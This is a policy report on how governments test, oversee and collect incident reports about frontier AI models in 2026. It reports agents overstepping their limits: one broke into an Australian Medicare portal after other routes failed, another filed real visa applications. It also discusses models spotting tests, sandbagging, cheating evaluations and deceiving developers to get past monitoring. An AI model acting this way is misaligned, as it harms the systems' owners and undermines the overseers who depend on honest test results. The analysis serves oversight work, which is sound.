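CAISI's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, shows how a public evaluator can draw on outside expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, experts compiled the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

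Scale wrote the government's test and kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. However, Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The questions may still be good, but CAISI would be wise to keep some that Scale has never seen.

In June 2026 the lead role in reviewing new models moved to the National Security Agency (NSA). Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability and let the NSA's director decide which models it covers. The order gives NIST a consulting role in designing the scheme but does not list it among those the director must consult about a particular model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the White House chose an intelligence agency over a civilian one.

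The choice of the NSA is easy to defend on competence. The agency breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, and probably knows more about hacking than anyone at NIST. It can also work with classified information that CAISI's unclassified evaluations have to leave out. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so CAISI remains responsible for chemical and biological risks. The NSA is also likely to use the abilities it measures, and might prefer that a model's strongest hacking abilities stay available.

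Outsiders have very little information with which to judge the NSA's testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Developers can decline to share a model early, but they cannot opt out of the benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). Presumably the NSA can run its tests on the public version of any model.

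The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so their funding comes from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than from developers. They would therefore be good at spotting a developer's exaggerations but might be more hesitant to contradict the NSA.

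### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these evaluators with a legal right to access a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the documents it has requested aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying. It can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the power extends to models not yet on the market.

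The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers for refusing access, giving incomplete or misleading answers, or breaking the act's other rules (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, mainly to companies with which it had no informal contact. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that companies with models in the strictest class got extra questions about their duties, and that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and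 was testing both. But Cornelißen's timeline of the first six weeks includes no formal evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission's power to compel access can work without being used, because a developer that knows about it has less reason to refuse a request. This may be how ENISA got its two models, but it may equally have been through goodwill, which AISI depends on. Nobody will know how strong the power is until a developer resists, for example by offering the public version of a model when the Commission wants one without safeguards. The AI Office is also not independent of politics, because the Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of these developers are based.

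| Evaluator | Right to a model | Known testing | Main doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | More than 30 models by April 2026 | Needs developers' goodwill |
| CAISI | None; agreements with five developers | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Also promotes American AI |
| NSA | None; developers may offer up to 30 days | Not public | Sets the standard and judges models by it |
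| EU AI Office | Yes, with fines for refusal | No formal evaluation in the first six weeks | Belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade |

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator's access can range from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the developer's office. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss a good deal. It recommends giving them access to the model's inner workings and to "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

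| What the evaluator gets | What a clean result then supports |
|---|---|
| The product that customers use | These testers did not get past this product's safeguards |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | The model could not do the task with these tools and this much effort |
| The model's written reasoning, and permission to fine-tune it | The model was probably not holding back, and a little extra training does not unlock the ability |
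| The weights and the activity inside the model | A search for hidden abilities or motives also found nothing |
| Internal documents, logs and interviews with staff | The tested version is the one on sale, and the developer's own tests agree |

These levels of access limit only what an evaluator can conclude from finding nothing. If a tester with a customer account gets a model to plan a working attack, the model has the ability, and deeper access would not change that. If the tester fails, the safeguards may be strong, the tester may be poor at getting round them, or the model may lack the ability. Testing without the safeguards rules out the first two explanations. The difference matters because someone may later find a way round the safeguards, or steal the weights and remove them.

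NIST says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, which implies that sometimes they don't. A published result is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what access it had, as AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Internal documents can show whether the model an evaluator tested is the one the developer released, which questioning cannot establish. A developer may give the evaluator one version in March, train it further, and release the result in April under the same name. Training records would reveal the change. An evaluator could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version.

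The main argument against deep access is security. Each additional copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft, and each tester who sees trade secrets may one day work for a competitor. Executive Order 14409 therefore lets developers insist on protection against leaks and disloyal insiders. Evaluators can work on the developer's own computers so that the weights never leave, but the developer may then be able to see the test questions and train the next model on them. Using a secure computer that neither side fully controls reduces that risk, but is slower and more expensive. For a short test of a modest model, access to a version without safeguards may be enough, and the heavier arrangements are best kept for models near a result threshold.

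### When the model suspects a test

Some recent models sometimes identify their situation as a possible test. They may mention this in their written reasoning, or pick up on clues such as a supposed company with no customers and a suspiciously convenient set of passwords. A model that does this isn't necessarily deceiving anyone and may behave exactly as it would anyway, but evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it.

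The effect on a clean result can be large. Suppose that one in five new models has a dangerous tendency, that a test reveals the tendency 90% of the time when a model behaves naturally, and that harmless models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous:

> (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and the chance that a model is dangerous after passing rises to about 12%. If all of them recognise it, the chance stays at 20% and the evaluator learns nothing from the test.

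The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will obey an instruction to stop. Tests of ability suffer less, because a model can't hack a network in a test unless it is able to, so a success is still good evidence. A failure is weaker evidence than it was, because a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can also inflate their results by cheating, for example by finding the answer instead of solving the task. CAISI has published research on agents that do this.

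Evaluators can make tests more like real work, but better models will detect subtler clues that they are being tested. Evaluators can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, and check whether it behaves differently when they suppress those signs. That requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the experiment. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use avoid the problem, but they are available only after the model is released. All these methods require more than a customer account, so a commitment that lets the developer decide the level of access becomes less useful to a government as models recognise tests more often.

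### Who pays the auditor

Governments may not be able to hire enough testers, but private firms could do some of the work. Britain's government sees this work as a potential export industry, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the world market for checking AI systems could reach $276 billion by 2030. In other industries, a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the customer.

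Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to have the regulator's approval. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

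- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, so a plant could not reward a lenient one;
- other technicians went back to a random fifth of the readings and measured again;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one. The overall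 drop was modest, at 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment and repeat measurements. Chimney smoke also has a true reading that a second technician can check. Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. For example, a government institute could rerun a fifth of an auditor's automated hacking tests on the same model. Other tests depend on judgement, such as whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Honest auditors may disagree about that, and paying them to agree would only encourage them to copy each other.

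### Should auditors need a licence?

Two American proposals include rules for auditors. One is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill that will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The other is a draft that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

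There are decent reasons not to require evaluators to hold a licence. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of the best are small non-profits that might not survive a long application process. A fixed list of qualifications would soon go out of date. A government could also use licences to shut out an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it or a company it favoured.

The argument for licensing auditors is that without it a developer can hire whichever one is easiest to please. A licence sets a minimum standard of competence and, more importantly, auditors risk losing it. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, although the companies still choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft deserves close scrutiny because the company would itself be audited, though that interest doesn't make the draft wrong.

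The Gujarat case suggests that who chooses, pays and checks auditors may matter more than whether they are licensed. Gujarat's auditors already had official approval, yet they passed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. A law could require these changes without licences, while a licensing law that let developers pick and pay their auditors could repeat Gujarat's old system. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a lighter form of approval, in which the national accreditation service would certify firms against requirements that AISI helped to write. This would address competence but leave open who pays the auditors.

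Developers can withhold access to models as well as money. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide models, and a developer that dislikes a report can be slower to share its next model. Central payment would not prevent this. An auditor would need its own right of access, or a government that has that right and can pass it on, as the Commission can when it appoints outside experts.

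Random assignment would be harder to copy from Gujarat, because it needs a pool of qualified evaluators. If there were only three or four, a developer would soon know them all, and some would have to stand aside because they had advised the developer or employed its former staff. Central payment and repeat tests would work even with a single evaluator. A government could start with those two measures, funded by a levy on the developers its law covers, and add random assignment once there were enough evaluators.

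## Reporting: who must be told what, and by when

A developer or an evaluator can discover that a model is dangerous long before any official hears about it. Reporting duties can shorten the delay. Developers may have to give a government their test results and send it incident reports, which are notices that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The government may also have to tell the public or the legislature what it has learned.

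Test results show what a model can do under conditions chosen in advance, while incident reports describe what it did outside those conditions, including things nobody thought to test. Public reports let outsiders check whether officials acted on this information.

Most plans include only some of these duties. Executive Order 14110 covered test results but not incidents, while Australia's November 2026 proposal covers incidents but not test results. Britain imposes none of the three on AI developers or on itself. In September, Chi Onwurah wrote from the House of Commons to ask the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The October package promised to look at near-miss reporting, which suggests that little was in place.

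### What California requires, step by step

California's SB 53 includes a version of all three duties and places most of them on "large frontier developers", the companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Such a company must first publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also follow the framework, but the act only requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could comply by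 saying that it rarely uses them.

The company must publish a second document, a transparency report, when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the company can publish it on release, outsiders may have no time to read it before people start using the model. Releasing a model means making it available to third parties for use, and giving it to an evaluator does not count, so a model that never leaves the company does not need a report.

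The act partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. A company that made no such assessment would have nothing to summarise.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The notice must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

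The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

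Only the last of these can catch a near miss.

The act also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

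California's AI law limits its whistleblower protections to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem does not qualify and has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

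Finally, the state must report to its own legislature. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Legislators will be able to see how many incidents there were, but may not be able to identify companies with repeated incidents.

### Trust but verify

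SB 53's design comes from an earlier expert report for the state, which called the approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, examines how to put that approach into practice. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to address this by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to check their claims.

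Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to settle several questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also think the state needs a stronger system of evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. The contributors and advisers know the subject well, but some work for organisations that the recommendations would affect. One contributor now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the advisers works at OpenAI.

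Under SB 53, the state mostly has to trust what developers report. Nearly everything it receives is a summary the developer wrote, and the act gives officials no right to inspect a model or rerun a test. The act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing that ban depends on someone discovering that a statement is false. Under the act, the person most likely to do so is a whistleblower from a small group of employees.

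The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. The announcement also presents new recommendations, not yet law, that would require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and to report more kinds of safety incident.

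### New York, Illinois and the EU

AEI lists incident reporting among the main elements of all three states' frontier AI laws. New York's law originally defined an incident more broadly than California's. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments brought the definition close to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

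The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines according to the kind of harm. The clock starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar authority for the 24-hour notice |
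| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |

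New York's reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but a short deadline is of little use if few incidents meet the definition of a reportable one. Unlike New York's and California's rules, the EU code counts a serious cyberattack as reportable even if no one is hurt. For AI agents that break into computers, this difference in definition matters more than the length of the deadline.

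### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data.

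The main dates were:

- **18 June** (19 June in Australia): the agent breaches the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
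- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability is real.
- **19 September:** the news has reached the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the response.

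SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, notice would have been due by 27 August, 15 days after OpenAI recorded it. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Its definition of an incident resembled New York's original one and might have covered both attacks.

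New York's amended act would probably have excluded the breach for the same reasons, and neither that act nor the Illinois act was in force at the time. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report of a qualifying incident would have been due by 15 August.

The EU code comes closest to covering the breach. OpenAI has signed it, and an agent hacking a government server is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. The reporting deadline would have been 17 August. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not "serious", because it found no evidence of access to personal data, or that the duty did not cover an internal agent attacking a website outside the EU. The AI Office would have had to decide whether either argument was valid.

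A notice that met these deadlines would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU. SB 53 lets officials pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the hacked system. OpenAI could have complied fully with any of the three laws without Australia finding out. Ordinary breach laws would not have helped much, because they usually require the attacked organisation to report, and Services Australia had not noticed the attack.

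The timeline also shows that a deadline can do little by itself. The email came 84 days after the breach. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and all the deadlines above start only once the developer knows about it. The strictest would have cut at most 26 of the remaining 29 days. Shortening the first 55 would take a rule that makes developers monitor their agents while the agents are running. The government was responsible for the nine days after the email, and a named contact who answers at any hour would have been quicker than a public inbox that staff check once a day.

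### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, the US government responded to a similar incident, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the activity in late September and told the government about two weeks later.

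On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded with a public statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation" in the statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published in full. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

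The demand seems to have little legal force. The statement cites no statute and specifies no penalty for staying silent. It refers to a memorandum of understanding between the president and the leading laboratories, which Trump has called "morally binding". A company that ignored the demand might anger the White House, and it could be prosecuted if the incident itself was a crime.

The demand is also vague. It doesn't define an "incident", and "immediately" could mean an hour or a week. Companies also had no settled place to send their reports. The task force began to address this on 15 October, when it adopted its charter and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system to give the government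 early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. A day later, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training.

The White House went further than the state laws in one respect by telling Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. A duty like that would have got the news to Services Australia.

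Michael's system could also change which incident reports California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. That standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If the state accepted one that didn't, companies could report only to the federal government, and California would learn about those incidents only if federal officials passed the reports on.

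### Arguments against early reporting

OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but it admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Its concern about reporting too early is reasonable, because first reports are often wrong, and officials who act on them may shut down a healthy system or blame the wrong company.

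A report can be useful before it is complete. OpenAI's email named the affected page and described how the model had got in, which was enough for Services Australia to start checking. Until then, the agency did not know about the weakness, which other attackers might also have found. Reporting in stages mostly removes the need to choose between a fast report and a complete one. The EU code calls for a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 also lets developers amend their reports.

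A harder problem is that a small office could receive so many reports that it misses the important ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in ten million led to a notice, a billion runs would produce 100 notices. One solution would be to require prompt notice whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, and to let developers report failed attempts in a monthly summary.

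Publishing a detailed account of how an agent broke into a server can help attackers do it again. That is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but a weak reason not to tell the government, which can keep a report confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. It also lets developers redact their published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must normally explain the redaction and must keep the original for five years. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and regulators could set a similar delay for the technical details of incidents.

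Confidentiality can protect reputations as well as systems. The Medicare documents show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A fixed publication date would stop either side from delaying indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

The objection about candour is the most serious. If honest reports lead to fines or lawsuits, a company's lawyers will make its reports as short and vague as they can, and its engineers may stop writing things down. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the White House publicly called its conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent". Another company could conclude that it is safer not to examine its own logs too closely.

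Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation and removed names from the reports it receives. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The US government may be taking a similar approach to AI. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

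The comparison has limits. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name may not hide who it is. Broad immunity would also let a careless developer report an attack to escape its consequences. A narrower rule could bar regulators from using a prompt report as evidence against the company but let them act on anything they found independently. Reporting late or hiding an incident could carry separate penalties. These would deter companies only if they thought they might get caught, which is a good reason to extend whistleblower protection to every employee who might see an incident.

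## Secret criteria and informal pressure in the American framework of 2026

The US government reviews new AI models under a seven-page document that it refuses to publish. Developers that joined the discussions know roughly what it contains, while their customers, independent researchers and allied governments have had to rely on leaks. Officials have also used export controls and private requests to influence when the public could use particular models. Developers have clearly taken the government seriously, but it is much harder for anyone else to know whether officials test the right models, treat companies alike and allow safe models to be released on time.

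### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The review is based on an order the White House issued on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns protecting American computers from hackers, and only section 3 deals with reviewing models. The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a benchmark for hacking ability and a framework through which developers could share their models.

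Section 3(a) makes the benchmarking process classified. It also calls for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and leaves that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. The wording is unclear about whether the director sets the general threshold, applies it to each model, or both, and there is no deadline for a decision. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified too, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

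Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies as a covered model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners. Some press reports described them as a wait before public release, a misreading according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to a model, so a developer could comply fully while the public waited for months. Foreign testers may have to wait too, as AISI did in September.

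Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is a smaller concession than it seems because, as Just Security explains, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none.

Two provisions in section 5 matter as much as the denial. Section 5(a) preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. Section 5(c) means nobody can enforce the order in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, its developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

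The first reactions were fairly mild. The White House said on social media that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. PBS quoted Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen. The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part. It also warned that government systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

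### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The agencies were still working on the framework when the government intervened in two major releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic's models went offline for everyone, including Americans. This may be because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, and an online service cannot easily check its users' nationality.

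The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days, so it ended around 1 July. Universities, health systems and banks that had built services on the models learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their access.

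OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 during the shutdown. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces both statements. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business daily Yicai, that officials approved the early customers one at a time. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day.

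The government was also releasing less information about its own tests. Within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who cited national security. The instruction itself is not public. However, the results of a chemistry benchmark that CAISI later worked on with Scale AI are public.

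### The August framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline. On 4 August it went through the framework with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would get the details. An official had already told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified.

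Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. No single agency is in charge. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

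The limit on employees' access could be useful, because an unreleased model can do damage while still inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of one. But officials encouraged developers to submit models as close to release as possible, when staff may already have been using them for months.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that open-weight models are exempt. There are practical arguments for the exemption. The leading open models are less capable than the best American closed ones, and a voluntary American scheme could not make Chinese developers submit theirs. But testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model. The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models,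 so anyone who relied on the published text would have been wrong about which models the government planned to review.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the document's full text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, 2026). It sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) complains that the government had disclosed neither the participants nor the legal basis. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

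The parties also reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October Cairncross's office withheld all 30 of the records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Its letter came with an index describing each one, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

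- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

Every record in the index is withheld, but the messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework. The only record cited for the legal authority predates the order. The government may have other legal advice that fell outside the search, but the index gives no sign of a separate analysis for the framework.

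The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. In August, though, the White House official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or classified only part of it. The letter also cites exemptions for information protected by other laws and for confidential advice to the president and agencies. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds, and the government appears not to have released an official text by early December.

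### The case for secrecy

Publishing a test can make its results unreliable. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the government reviews any model that completes 50. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail 20 of them. The model would score 40 and escape review, although its skill at similar tasks would be almost unchanged. If the tasks are on the internet, their solutions may also end up in a model's training data by accident and raise its score above its real ability.

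Detailed findings can also help attackers. A report might show which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, or describe a software flaw before anyone has fixed it. The NSA's threshold could reveal weaknesses in American defences, since it presumably reflects the kinds of attack officials think they would struggle to stop.

Informal talks are fast and need no new law. Before the June order, the conservative James Madison Institute recommended that developers share unusually capable new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, so that the government could spot threats and respond through existing channels. Developers may also speak more freely in private. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a company might stop providing its customers' names if it expected them to be made public.

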